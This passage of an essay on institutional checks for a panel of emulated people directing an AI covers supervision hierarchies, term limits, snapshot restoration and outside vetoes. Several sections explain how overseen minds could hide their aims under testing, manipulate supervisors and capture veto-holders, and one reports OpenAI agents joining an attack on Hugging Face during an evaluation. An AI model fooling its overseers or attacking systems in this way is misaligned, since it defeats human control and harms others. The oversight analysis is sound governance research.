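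5. Some of the unmodified originals go on reviewing their colleagues through many later enhancements, and can still have them reversed.

On the panel of twelve, two members could try an enhancement while the other ten reviewed them. If the enhancement made the two power-hungry, they could not outvote the ten.

Bostrom recognizes that the whole scheme depends on the tests. Reviewers can check a test only on existing minds, but must then rely on it for more capable ones. He recommends small steps and long trials, but the risks of many small steps add up. Suppose each enhancement has a 5% chance of corrupting its users, and reviewers miss one corruption in ten. Each step then has a 0.5% chance of letting corruption through. The chance that this happens at least once is about 5% over ten steps and 39% over a hundred. Smaller steps should each carry less risk, and the originals may later catch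 corruption they missed at first, but nobody knows how much either would lower these figures.

Emulations could hide their aims when they know they are being tested, so Bostrom would also make the supervision permanent. Each tier of emulations would watch a slightly more capable tier below it. He imagines one police agent for every two workers, one special-police agent for every two police agents, and so on. The tiers add 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … of the original workforce, so supervision at most doubles the cost. If the twelve panel members were the bottom tier, the tiers above them would have 6, 3, 2 and 1 supervisors. These twelve extra emulations would double the running cost if they ran at the same speed as the panel.

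Supervisors in this scheme can record everything their subordinates say and do, listen to their inner speech, and reward, pause, delete or restore them. A few humans would control the whole structure, though they would be the slowest and least capable people in it. Bostrom compares their position to that of a demented king with an incompetent court.

### Can the cleverer members fool their reviewers?

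A subordinate who understands her supervisor better than he understands himself might persuade him that a harmful change is safe, or learn which signs of corruption he looks for and avoid showing them. Bostrom proposes putting the supervisors behind one-way glass. Subordinates would hear only the orders a supervisor chooses to pass down, so they could not easily study him or bargain with him.

This would stop many kinds of manipulation, but members could still manipulate a supervisor through the advice and decisions he has to read. A brilliant member who knows that he will read her report can tailor it to sway him, even if she has never met him. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing it, which helps the supervisor, but he has no known answer to check a plan for the next fifty years against.

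Bostrom also doubts whether the arrangement would survive a crisis. If the humans at the top found that most of the capable emulations were corrupt and tried to reverse years of enhancements, the emulations would have strong reasons to resist. He thinks human history suggests that the less capable side would lose, but he is less sure of this in a society that runs as software, where the weaker side can pause it. He calls the approach worth exploring but does not claim that it would work.

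The top of the hierarchy is the most worrying part of the design for outsiders, because the tiers that keep emulations obedient to honest supervisors would also keep them obedient to a tyrant. Bostrom acknowledges that power might corrupt whoever rules over such a hierarchy. Panel members in the top positions would have a perfectly loyal staff and nobody above them. They belong at the bottom, under biological outsiders who could veto any enhancement.

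The risk of manipulation is also a good reason not to enhance the panel at all. Twelve emulations of ordinary human ability can be fast without being cleverer than the people who check them. But an unenhanced panel would fall further behind its own AI and depend more on the information the AI provided.

### Two chambers with opposed interests

Designers could instead divide the twelve into two chambers of six and require four votes in each. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, an essay on Dahl's earlier work, describes the principle behind such arrangements, which is to use people's competitive energies so that nobody can impose their will on everyone else.

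The probabilities favour two chambers less than they first appear to. Suppose each member has an independent 40% chance of being an exploiter, as with the unscreened volunteers.

| Voting rule | Exploiters can pass a measure alone | Exploiters can block a measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| One panel, 7 of 12 votes | 16% | 33% |
| One panel, 9 of 12 votes | 1.5% | 77% |
| Two chambers, 4 of 6 votes in each | 3.2% | 70% |

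Two chambers protect much better against a bad measure than a simple majority does, and a single panel that needs nine votes protects better still. But both arrangements make obstruction far easier, which is dangerous if the panel needs to act quickly, for example to halt a malfunctioning AI. Either chamber should therefore be able to stop the AI alone, while starting anything new should require both.

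The best case for two chambers therefore depends on their having opposed interests. Members of a single panel can agree on a theft and share the proceeds. If one chamber loses when the other gains, each has a reason to watch the other and refuse to go along with a theft. But twelve emulations all benefit from more hardware and protection from deletion, and dividing them into two chambers would not change those shared interests.

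Designers would have to create the opposition. One chamber could decide what the AI does, while another controlled the hardware and the snapshots. Outsiders could choose the second chamber and tie its members' future living standards to those of ordinary people. Its members could be emulations of people who are still alive, if Wyeth is right that such emulations would care about their originals. Both chambers would need to run at the same speed, or the slower one could not keep up with the other's work.

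Even then, the chambers could trade favours. The first could approve extra hardware for the second in return for an easy inspection, which would harm people neither chamber represents. Housing the chambers separately and requiring them to conduct all business with each other in writing would make private deals harder and give outsiders a record to read.

### Signs of a bad selection

Outsiders can detect several kinds of rigged or careless selection without looking into any candidate's mind.

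- Hardly anybody fails. The screen in the example would turn away 38% of volunteers. If a selection body turns away 2%, either its candidates are remarkably good or its tests are useless.
- The organisers change the criteria after the names of the candidates are known.
- Many of those chosen already knew one another, or worked for the company that makes the emulations.
- The organisers of a lottery do not publish how many people declined. If nine in ten did, the winners are in effect volunteers.
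- Candidates may try again until they pass. An exploiter with a 20% chance of fooling the screen each time has a 67% chance of doing so within five attempts.
- Nobody can show that the emulation in office is the one that passed. Testers could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot before the trials, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders could then check the code again on the day the member is first switched on.

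## Limiting time in office with terms, rotation and restored copies

Outsiders can use selection to learn what members are like when they take office. But in the dictator-game experiments, honesty at the start did not protect leaders from the effects of power, so designers may also want to limit how long members serve. Governments have used fixed terms and rotation since antiquity, and researchers have measured some of the results. Operators could also restart an emulation from an old snapshot, but this has no human counterpart, so the case for it is based only on argument.

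### Why rulers should have to leave

A member who must leave soon has less to gain from a plot. With the figures used earlier, the reward needed to persuade her to report it falls from about 200 to about 6 if the plot can last only three more subjective years. Departures also break up alliances. If conspirators must tell every newcomer, and each newcomer reports the plot with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of the first three will expose them is about 49%.

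An older argument is that people govern with more restraint when they expect to become ordinary subjects again. Athens applied this idea extensively in its Council of 500, which prepared business for the citizens' assembly. Each of ten tribes supplied fifty councillors for one year, and nobody could serve more than twice in a lifetime. The tribes took turns running daily affairs, and the fifty councillors on duty chose a chairman by lot each day. He kept the city's seal and the keys to its treasuries for a night and a day and could never be chairman again, so bribing him would have achieved very little.

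Over thirty years the Athenian council had 15,000 places, so at least 7,500 different men sat on it, from perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens at any one time. A panel of twelve with three-year terms would seat 120 people in thirty years, out of 8 billion, so hardly any outsider could expect a turn. Athenian rotation was also limited to male citizens. Councillors went back to being ordinary citizens, but women, slaves and resident foreigners, whom the citizens also ruled, never had a seat. Retired panel members would similarly go back to being emulations, and would not share the position of people who were never emulated.

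In 451 BC Rome suspended its ordinary magistrates and gave ten men, the decemvirs, a year to write down its laws. According to the historian Livy, they took turns presiding, and people could appeal from one to another. A second board of ten, elected to finish the work, secretly swore to hold no more elections and stayed on when their year ended. They gave up power only after the army and the common people walked out of the city. Livy wrote more than four centuries later, and historians doubt many of his details. If his outline is right, the time limit failed because Rome had no other official who could call an election.

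### The trouble with a last term

A mayor who cannot run again does not risk losing the next election by stealing. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) compares first-term mayors in Brazil, who could seek re-election, with second-term mayors, who could not because the country limits mayors to two consecutive terms. Ferraz and Finan used federal auditors' reports on 496 municipalities chosen by public lottery, and added up the money lost to rigged tenders, diverted funds and inflated bills. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than those who could not, a difference of about $55,000 in an average municipality.

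Mayors were not randomly assigned the right to run for re-election, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. Ferraz and Finan compared places where the incumbent had barely won with places where he had barely lost. They also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election. The gap remained. They could not entirely rule out that mayors learn to steal with practice, but that would not easily explain why the gap nearly vanished where there were local media or a local public prosecutor.

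A single nonrenewable term would put every panel member in the position of a last-term mayor from the first day. Letting outsiders reappoint a member once would postpone the problem to the second term. The result for media and prosecutors is more encouraging, since it suggests that a last term does less harm when somebody can expose or punish abuses. But towns with their own press may differ from other towns in ways that the comparison missed, and emulated panel members might run faster than the people overseeing them, which was not true of the mayors and their prosecutors.

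### Newcomers and permanent staff

Fifteen American states limit how long their legislators can serve. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews research comparing these states with states that have no limits. The evidence comes largely from surveys of legislators, staff, lobbyists and reporters, together with case studies of pairs of states. Limits brought in new people. In 2001, for example, 84% of the members of Michigan's upper house were new. But governors and civil servants gained influence over policy, and legislators supervised government agencies less, mostly because they lacked experience.

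The effect on lobbyists was mixed. They lost their friendships with powerful veterans and had to win over newcomers, who distrusted them but depended on them more for information. Legislatures responded by hiring more experienced staff and starting training programmes. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that the resulting laws were better or worse.

Term limits did not bring in the ordinary citizens supporters hoped for. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found virtually no effect on the kinds of people elected (*The effects of term limits on state legislatures*). Departing members often moved to the other chamber, a party post or a job on the legislature's staff, so many of them never went back to being ordinary citizens. Findings conflict on whether limits made legislators more public-spirited. Carey, Niemi and Powell report in *Term Limits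 in State Legislatures* that limits raised the priority members gave to the needs of the whole state, but later work that Niemi and Rulison cite found that term-limited members paid less attention to those needs.

On a panel, the AI, the hardware operator and any long-serving staff would be in the position of the governor and the civil service. The analogy is fairly close because the shift of power came from a gap in experience, which emulations could also have. Fast training before they take office would narrow that gap. Designers should also bar former members from the panel's staff and from any second chamber, or the same people will keep moving from one office to another.

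### How presidents outstay their terms

A term limit helps only if the ruler obeys it. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced what happened to 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose terms were due to expire from 2000 onwards. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. Two thirds of their 60 attempts succeeded. They all used legal procedures rather than openly ignoring the constitution, and a panel could imitate each of those procedures.

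| What presidents did | Attempts | Success rate | What a panel could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended the constitution | 40 | 60% | Vote to change its own charter |
| Wrote a new constitution and restarted the count | 5 | 100% | Claim that a member restored from a snapshot has served no terms |
| Had courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% | Ask a friendly tribunal to count time on the more convenient clock |
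| Installed a successor they hoped to control | 6 | 33% | Give the seat to a copy of the departing member |
| Delayed elections | 3 | 100% | Declare that replacing members during an emergency is too dangerous |

Of the ways presidents have tried to evade term limits, installing a successor they could control worked least often, presumably because someone with the powers of office has little need to obey a predecessor. A panel member's copy might be a more reliable successor, at least until its interests diverged from the member's. Designers could prevent this by applying the limit to the template, so that time served by any copy of a person counts toward a single limit.

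Versteeg and colleagues found only one court, in Colombia, that had stopped a president from staying past the term limit, and courts contributed to about 30% of the successful evasions. Most of the failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters set fire to the parliament building. But protests take days or weeks to organise, and a panel running at 100 times human speed would have about two subjective years to respond to a movement that formed in a week.

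Elected bodies also extend their own limits. New York's voters had restricted city officials to two terms, but in 2008 the City Council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third. Two years later voters restored the old limit by three to one. Niemi and Rulison note that the only version on the ballot exempted officials already in office. A panel's charter should instead apply any longer term only to people who have not yet joined.

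### Two clocks

Term limits are effective partly because anyone can easily tell when a term has expired. But members of a fast panel would experience more years than the people they rule, so the two groups would count a term differently. If designers set the term at T subjective years instead of calendar years, a panel with n seats and a speed-up of s needs n·s/T appointments per calendar year. The options for twelve seats and a three-year term are as follows.

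| Rule | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three calendar years | 15 subjective years, 4 appointments a year | 300 subjective years, 4 appointments a year |
| Three subjective years | About 7 calendar months, 20 appointments a year | About 11 calendar days, 400 appointments a year |

At a speed-up of 100, a term limit set in calendar time has little effect. A member with 300 subjective years left to serve would need a reward of about 190 to inform on a profitable plot, compared with 200 if she could stay forever. If the twelve terms end at regular intervals, a newcomer arrives every three calendar months, which gives the existing members 25 subjective years between arrivals to agree on a cover story.

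Under the subjective limit, a different panel takes office every eleven days, and few outsiders could follow who was on it. In the earlier example, 62% of volunteers pass the screen, so testers would have to examine about 645 people a year to fill 400 seats. At $58 million per person for 300 trials, that would cost about $37 billion a year.

Frequent replacement also makes it more likely that at least one panel will have an exploiter majority. Each panel of screened volunteers had a 0.03% chance of having one. Three-year calendar terms would mean ten complete panels in thirty years, and a chance of about 0.3% that at least one had an exploiter majority. Eleven-day terms would mean about a thousand panels, and a chance of 23%. Such a panel would be due to leave within eleven days, but it would experience those days as three years, during which it could look for a way to stay.

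Clever scheduling cannot remove the dilemma, because twelve seats at a speed-up of 100 require people to live through 1,200 subjective years of work in every calendar year. Designers can reduce the total only by running the members less. A member who runs at 100 times human speed for 14.4 minutes a day, and is paused for the rest, lives one subjective day in each calendar day. Her three-year term then lasts three years in both subjective and calendar time, and the panel can still run for longer in an emergency. But the AI would have no direction from the panel for 99% of the day, so it would need standing orders that are safe to leave in force.

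A sensible rule would limit both calendar time and subjective time in office, and end the term when either limit is reached. If the limits were three calendar years and ten subjective years, a member who ran continuously at five times human speed would leave after two calendar years, and outsiders would have to fill six seats a year.

### Where former members go

Whether members leave quietly depends on what happens to them next. Suppose keeping the seat is worth V to a member, retirement is worth R, and an attempt to stay succeeds with probability q but costs her everything if it fails. She will try to stay if

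q·V > R.

If q is two thirds, the success rate among presidents who tried to stay in office, retirement has to be worth at least two thirds as much as the seat to deter a member from trying. That success rate is probably too high for an ordinary member, because presidents who expected to fail may not have tried.

Deletion makes R zero, so any chance of a successful takeover is worth taking, and a threat to delete failed usurpers adds no deterrent. Deletion is also the hardest option to justify, because it may amount to killing members for having served. A template's consent before the scan does little to justify it, since the emulation has had years of life that the template never knew about.

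Pausing a member looks gentler and costs little, since a stored emulation needs no processors, but she depends entirely on other people to restart her. If the promise to restart her has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, through bankruptcy, war or a change in the law, a member due to wake in fifty years has a 39% chance of never waking. If she does wake, the people she loved may be dead. An early restart date and several independent custodians would make the promise more credible. While paused, she cannot give evidence about her colleagues and does not live under the rules she made.

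Retirement at normal human speed is the most decent of the three options, and the only one that returns a panel member to something like an ordinary life. If she served a term of three subjective years on a panel running at 100 times human speed, she would have been away from her family for only eleven days, but after three subjective centuries she might hardly remember them.

Retirement is also expensive. At a speed-up of 5, terms of three subjective years would add 20 retired members each calendar year. Even if five of them could take turns on the hardware that one serving member needs, each would cost about $70 million a year. After ten years there would be 200, costing $14 billion a year in total, more than three times the cost of running the panel. Outsiders would be tempted to break their promise, and a member who foresaw this would have a reason to stay in office. Longer subjective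 terms would reduce the cost of treating retired members well, because there would be fewer of them, but would also slow rotation.

Members may also be more willing to leave office if they are guaranteed a chance to be considered again after a calendar term or two. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to comply with a limit that only forces a temporary exit. Other political forces can grow stronger while the president is away. However, panel members who expect to serve together again can return each other's secret favours, and two allies could take turns in one seat. Outsiders should therefore decide who returns, and should not send old colleagues back together.

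### Restoring members from snapshots

Outsiders could instead keep the same twelve people and undo the effects of time in office. They would save a copy of each member on the day she takes office, then stop her once every subjective year and restart her from that copy. She would have at most a year to become greedy, and would forget any alliance she had formed since the copy was made. This fits the results of the dictator games, because each restart returns her to the period when honesty still predicted how leaders behaved.

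*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes similar methods for keeping an institution's original values. When a new kind of problem or a high-stakes decision arises, the institution could start a completely reset AI or emulation whose values have had no chance to drift. Because that mind must first learn what has happened, the institution could start several copies, brief them in different ways and have them discuss the answer. Minds that need long memories for their work could keep them, supervised by minds with shorter memories.

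They also suggest taking a majority vote among minds with slightly different histories. If each of five minds has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that three or more have drifted is under 1%. The vote protects against random drift, but power may push people in the same direction, towards taking more, and all five could then go wrong together. Restoring earlier copies is the better remedy for that kind of change.

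The main drawback of restoring members from a snapshot is that they lose what they learned in office. If a term lasts one subjective year and a restored member needs two months to catch up, she spends a sixth of her term on briefings and never has more than ten months' experience in the job. Even state legislators with several years in office lost influence to people who had been there longer. A panel whose members were always new would probably lose much more to an AI and staff who were never reset, particularly if the AI and staff wrote the briefings. The briefings would also get longer as the snapshot aged, because members would eventually wake up decades out of date.

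Restoration raises a milder version of the moral problem with deletion. Losing a day may be no worse than forgetting an evening, but a member restored after ten years loses ten years of thoughts and attachments, and the person she had become no longer exists. With frequent restoration she loses less each time, but she has to live the same year over and over, which few people would knowingly accept.

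Whoever holds the snapshots could also use them to steer votes. Suppose the operator saves every member each subjective week for three years, about 156 versions of each. A member who wavered over a proposal will have favoured it in some weeks and opposed it in others. To pass the proposal, the operator could restore seven members to weeks when they favoured it, and all seven would vote sincerely. To prevent this, outsiders could fix one restoration point for each member in advance, restore everyone on a published schedule, and require three of five independent keyholders to unlock a snapshot.

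### The same tools in the hands of a captured panel

A panel that had already become a ruling class could also restore its members, but from snapshots taken after they had learned to enjoy power. Any member who developed doubts would lose them at the next restoration. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the future locked in once the range of ways it could turn out has greatly narrowed. They argue that human-level AI would make it feasible to preserve almost any set of values, and an institution that pursues them, for millions of years, but they say little about how likely anyone is to do this.

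*AGI and Lock-in* lists the main reasons past governments did not last, most of which would be weaker for a captured panel. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a panel that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Replacing soldiers with loyal AI would make coups and revolts less likely to succeed. New technologies have favoured new values by helping groups with those values gain power, but an overwhelmingly dominant panel could keep any such group weak. Copies of its members stored in many places would survive fires and earthquakes, and digital error correction would keep the copies from decaying.

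Emulations also do not age, so they would escape the limit that ageing places on every human ruler's time in office. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. The essay cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and loyal AI might protect a panel from many of those as well.

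Value drift is the least certain part of the argument. People seem to store their values in a tangle of habits and intuitions, so an emulation's values may change as it learns. A captured panel could respond by keeping its members away from anything that might change their minds, even if that meant halting philosophy and much of technology. It could act in stages, first securing itself for a few decades and then using that time to prepare for the next few centuries, so outsiders might never see a single step alarming enough to resist.

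Outsiders can use the same techniques to protect a term limit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good if only a few approved processes, such as democratic voting, could change an institution. The panel's AI could accept orders only from members with a valid digital credential, and each credential could expire on a fixed date that the twelve members cannot change by vote. The decemvirs could stay in office because their limit took effect only if they called an election. But if nobody could change the rule, any mistake in it would be permanent too, such as a term that turned out to be far too long, so somebody outside the panel needs the power to amend it.

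## Giving outsiders a veto that the panel cannot absorb

Outsiders need a way to stop a harmful decision before the members' terms run out, as well as the power to amend those terms. They could appoint veto-holders, who are people or bodies outside the panel that can block its decisions. But the panel could absorb the veto by choosing the veto-holders, paying them, persuading them, or offering to turn them into emulations with seats on the panel.

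Nobody has ever vetoed an emulation's decision, so the evidence in this section comes from experiments with AI systems and from human institutions, including two AI companies. The rest of this section is argument about how emulations would differ from both.

### Four ways to stop a panel

The narrowest veto covers single decisions. The panel submits a plan, such as letting its AI design viruses for medical research, and may not carry it out until the veto-holders approve. This can prevent a particular harm, but only if the panel submits the plan. Members could split a large plan into steps too small to need approval, or call it routine maintenance. Requiring approval means that a plan cannot go ahead if the veto-holders don't respond. If plans went ahead unless somebody objected in time, the panel would benefit whenever the veto-holders were ill or overworked.

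The panel's authority could also lapse unless outsiders renew it. The AI might accept the members' orders for 90 days and then wait for a renewal. This can end a slow abuse that no single decision revealed, and outsiders don't have to prove anything. But 90 days is almost 25 subjective years for members running at 100 times human speed, so a lapse would come too late to prevent a quick seizure of power. Renewal is also all or nothing, and outsiders who rely on the panel's AI will hesitate to let the panel's authority lapse because of an unfair budget.

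Physical control of electricity and hardware works even against members who ignore a refusal. Whoever holds the switches can pause all twelve members at once. However, pausing them does not stop an AI already carrying out their orders, so the AI needs a separate switch. Neither switch is much use if copies are running in another building.

Removing members who keep proposing harmful plans stops them, provided the AI then obeys their successors, but it does not undo what the removed members have already done.

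### What a refusal cannot achieve

None of these powers can make the panel do anything good. Veto-holders can reject a bad vaccine programme, but they cannot design a better one or make the AI carry it out. Suppose the panel proposes a plan that would create benefits worth 100, with 10 going to outsiders and 90 to its own members. If the only alternative is nothing, the veto-holders do better by accepting. The panel can keep making such offers as long as it alone decides what to propose.

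The panel will make better offers if its members also lose something when veto-holders refuse. The charter could freeze the members' hardware budget until the two sides agree, or let veto-holders put a rival plan to a popular vote. Veto-holders can abuse this leverage. Someone who can block a medicine for 8 billion people can demand a favour for letting it through, so no single person should hold a veto for long.

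### How many of five should have to object?

Suppose outsiders appoint five veto-holders, and the panel has captured each of them with probability 0.3. A captured veto-holder never objects to a bad decision, and an honest one always does. Each of the five, captured or honest, mistakenly objects to 5% of good decisions.

If one objection is enough to block a decision, a bad decision passes only when the panel has captured all five outsiders. The chance of that is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. But a good decision passes only if nobody objects by mistake, so the chance of blocking it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

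| Objections needed to block | Bad decision passes | Good decision blocked | Bad decision passes under shared pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 23% | 10% |
| Two | 3% | 2% | 11% |
| Three | 16% | 0.1% | 17% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to pass a bad decision than to block a good one. If one proposal in ten is bad and the five are independent, requiring two objections does the least harm as long as passing a bad decision is between about 1.5 and 65 times as harmful as blocking a good one. A hospital budget probably falls in that range. An irreversible decision, such as giving the AI control of its own power supply, may well lie above it, in which case one objection should be enough.

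Mistaken objections are also easier to repair than mistaken approvals, because the panel can answer the objection and resubmit the plan. Under the one-objection rule, about 5% of good decisions would fail twice if the two reviews made independent mistakes. The charter should limit the number of attempts, though, because the panel could use the time between them to capture whoever objected.

The last column of the table adds a 10% chance that some pressure wins over all five veto-holders at once, and lowers their separate risks so that each is still captured with probability 0.3. For example, all five might rely on the same AI for advice, or come from countries whose hospitals the panel threatens to stop running. Letting a single objection block a decision then stops hardly more bad decisions than requiring two, but still blocks ten times as many good ones. Appointing ten veto-holders instead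 of five would not help, because the 10% risk would remain.

Designers should therefore worry less about how many veto-holders there are than about what they have in common. A court, an elected assembly and a body drawn by lot, each with its own budget and advisers in a different country, would be harder to win over together than five experts from one agency. No one involved should be allowed to accept emulation or a job from the panel for some years after leaving.

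### Thirty days outside and eight years inside

During a 30-day review, a panel with a speed-up of 100 has about eight subjective years to prepare for the answer, and a panel with a speed-up of 5 has five months. The members could spend that time improving their plan, but they could also study each veto-holder's past decisions or look for a way to get the same result without approval.

The number of decisions would also overwhelm reviewers. If the faster panel reached one decision every subjective day, it would submit 3,000 during a 30-day review. Veto-holders who could study only ten properly would have to approve or reject the rest unread. A better rule would require approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and let veto-holders review a random sample of the others.

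Outsiders could pause the members during a review, or run them at normal human speed so they can still answer questions. Either would leave the AI without fast direction, which could be harmful in an emergency. If infections double every five days, an epidemic grows 64-fold during a 30-day delay. The charter could allow the panel to switch off or disconnect a dangerous system at once. It could make any other emergency measure expire unless the veto-holders confirm it within three days, which would still be 300 subjective days for the faster panel.

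Emergency powers have worked before, under favourable conditions. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the example of the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in a crisis for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with a military threat within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this depended on two conditions: the dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, and he lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A panel running 100 times faster than humans would experience six months as fifty years, spent mostly in the company of its own members.

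Rivals are another reason to keep reviews short. If the panel's AI is six months ahead of a reckless competitor's, six consecutive 30-day reviews would use up the whole lead, while six simultaneous ones would use up one month. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis says the AI developer Anthropic delayed its Mythos model for several months while it felt it was leading. A company that is behind may be less willing to wait. A panel could also exaggerate its rivals' progress, so outsiders should ask for evidence before they agree to shorter reviews.

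### Talking the veto-holders round

Even with plenty of time, veto-holders may find the panel's arguments hard to resist. The best recent evidence concerns AI systems, not emulations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed an issue by text with an AI or a person, and rated the position again. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

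The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

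Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second to write, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters held an AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

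An emulated debater would not have an AI's store of facts, but running faster would give her some of the AI's advantage. At the debaters' pace, 294 words take more than eight minutes to write. At a speed-up of 5 they would take under two minutes, and at 100 about five seconds. During a veto-holder's hour-long lunch, an emulation running at 100 times human speed would have about four subjective days to look up facts for her next message. The members could also let their AI write their arguments, in which case the experiments would apply almost directly.

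Veto-holders would have some protection that the participants lacked, because they could take weeks, employ staff to check claims and hear from the other side. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still larger than the human persuaders' effect. The follow-up does not show how much of the effect would fade during a 30-day review, and panel members who spoke to veto-holders every day could renew it before it faded.

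The charter could limit the panel to one written case of fixed length, give an opponent the same space, and ban private conversations, much as Bostrom would keep his emulated supervisors behind one-way glass. These rules would remove the panel's speed advantage, but it could still persuade people. The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by almost ten points.

### Can outsiders understand what they approve?

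Veto-holders who can judge a plan for themselves have less need to trust the panel's account of it. Rost argues that theories of government have always tacitly assumed this ability. He calls the assumption cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds.

A central bank may publish little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governors, compare inflation with the target and appoint somebody else. Each check can make up for weakness in another. If the governors were far more intelligent than everyone else, legislators could not judge the published reasons, the answers to their questions or the results, so all the checks would weaken together.

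Rost tests this on an imagined superintelligent AI that has a limited mandate and tries to do its job. He finds that it fails four of six requirements for reasons built into the arrangement. People could not assess the reasons for its decisions, and they could not effectively contest its power. Its mandate would tend to grow because it would do nearly everything better than human institutions, and a fault in it could bring down the whole system. He thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two need new political theory.

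One objection is that requirements taken from democratic theory guarantee a bad result for any ruler much cleverer than the voters. Rost replies that the test isn't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on it. But even if human institutions can do well on some of the requirements, a superhuman ruler might not be able to, so the objection partly stands.

The argument applies to emulations less than it first seems to. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot access from reasoning that they could not follow even with full access, and he considers only the second kind the fundamental problem. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader have the same kind of mind, and emulations of ordinary people would have that kind of mind too. The difficulty would be the amount they write. If each of the twelve members wrote one such opinion every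 subjective week at a speed-up of 100, the panel would produce about 170 every calendar day.

Outsiders can keep up with the volume of the panel's work by slowing the panel down or by employing emulations that run equally fast. These emulations would understand the panel's members well but would share their interest in hardware and in not being deleted, so biological outsiders should keep the final decision.

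Rost's argument applies more strongly to members whom engineers have made cleverer, and most strongly to the panel's AI. If the members approve a plan because of a forecast that only the AI can check, even honest members cannot explain the plan to the veto-holders. All five veto-holders would be unable to judge it for the same reason, which is a form of the shared pressure in the voting example. The veto-holders should refuse to approve such plans unless outsiders can measure the results and reverse the decision.

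### OpenAI's board after November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the AI developer OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff. The twelve members of a panel could not take a workforce with them if dismissed, provided that the AI obeyed whoever held their seats.

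When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became a foundation that owns about a quarter of a new for-profit company, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests.

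The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had made two formal requests to delay models. He said nobody had pushed back, and that the committee's questions had caused other delays. But the coalition found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had any dedicated staff.

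A much harder test came in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. The agents were running in an internal evaluation, where a power to halt releases is little help. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, but the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

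On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had proposed letting simulated people set an AI's goal, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He wants people to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, his appointment raised the number of foundation directors who are not also on the company's board to two out of 11. The other nine would have to restrain a company they also direct.

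In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court has yet to decide whether he is right, but the state could sue without relying on the foundation's directors. A panel's outsiders would need a similar body with powers of its own.

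### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. The company therefore created a trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that the trust would gain, over time, the power to elect a majority of the directors.

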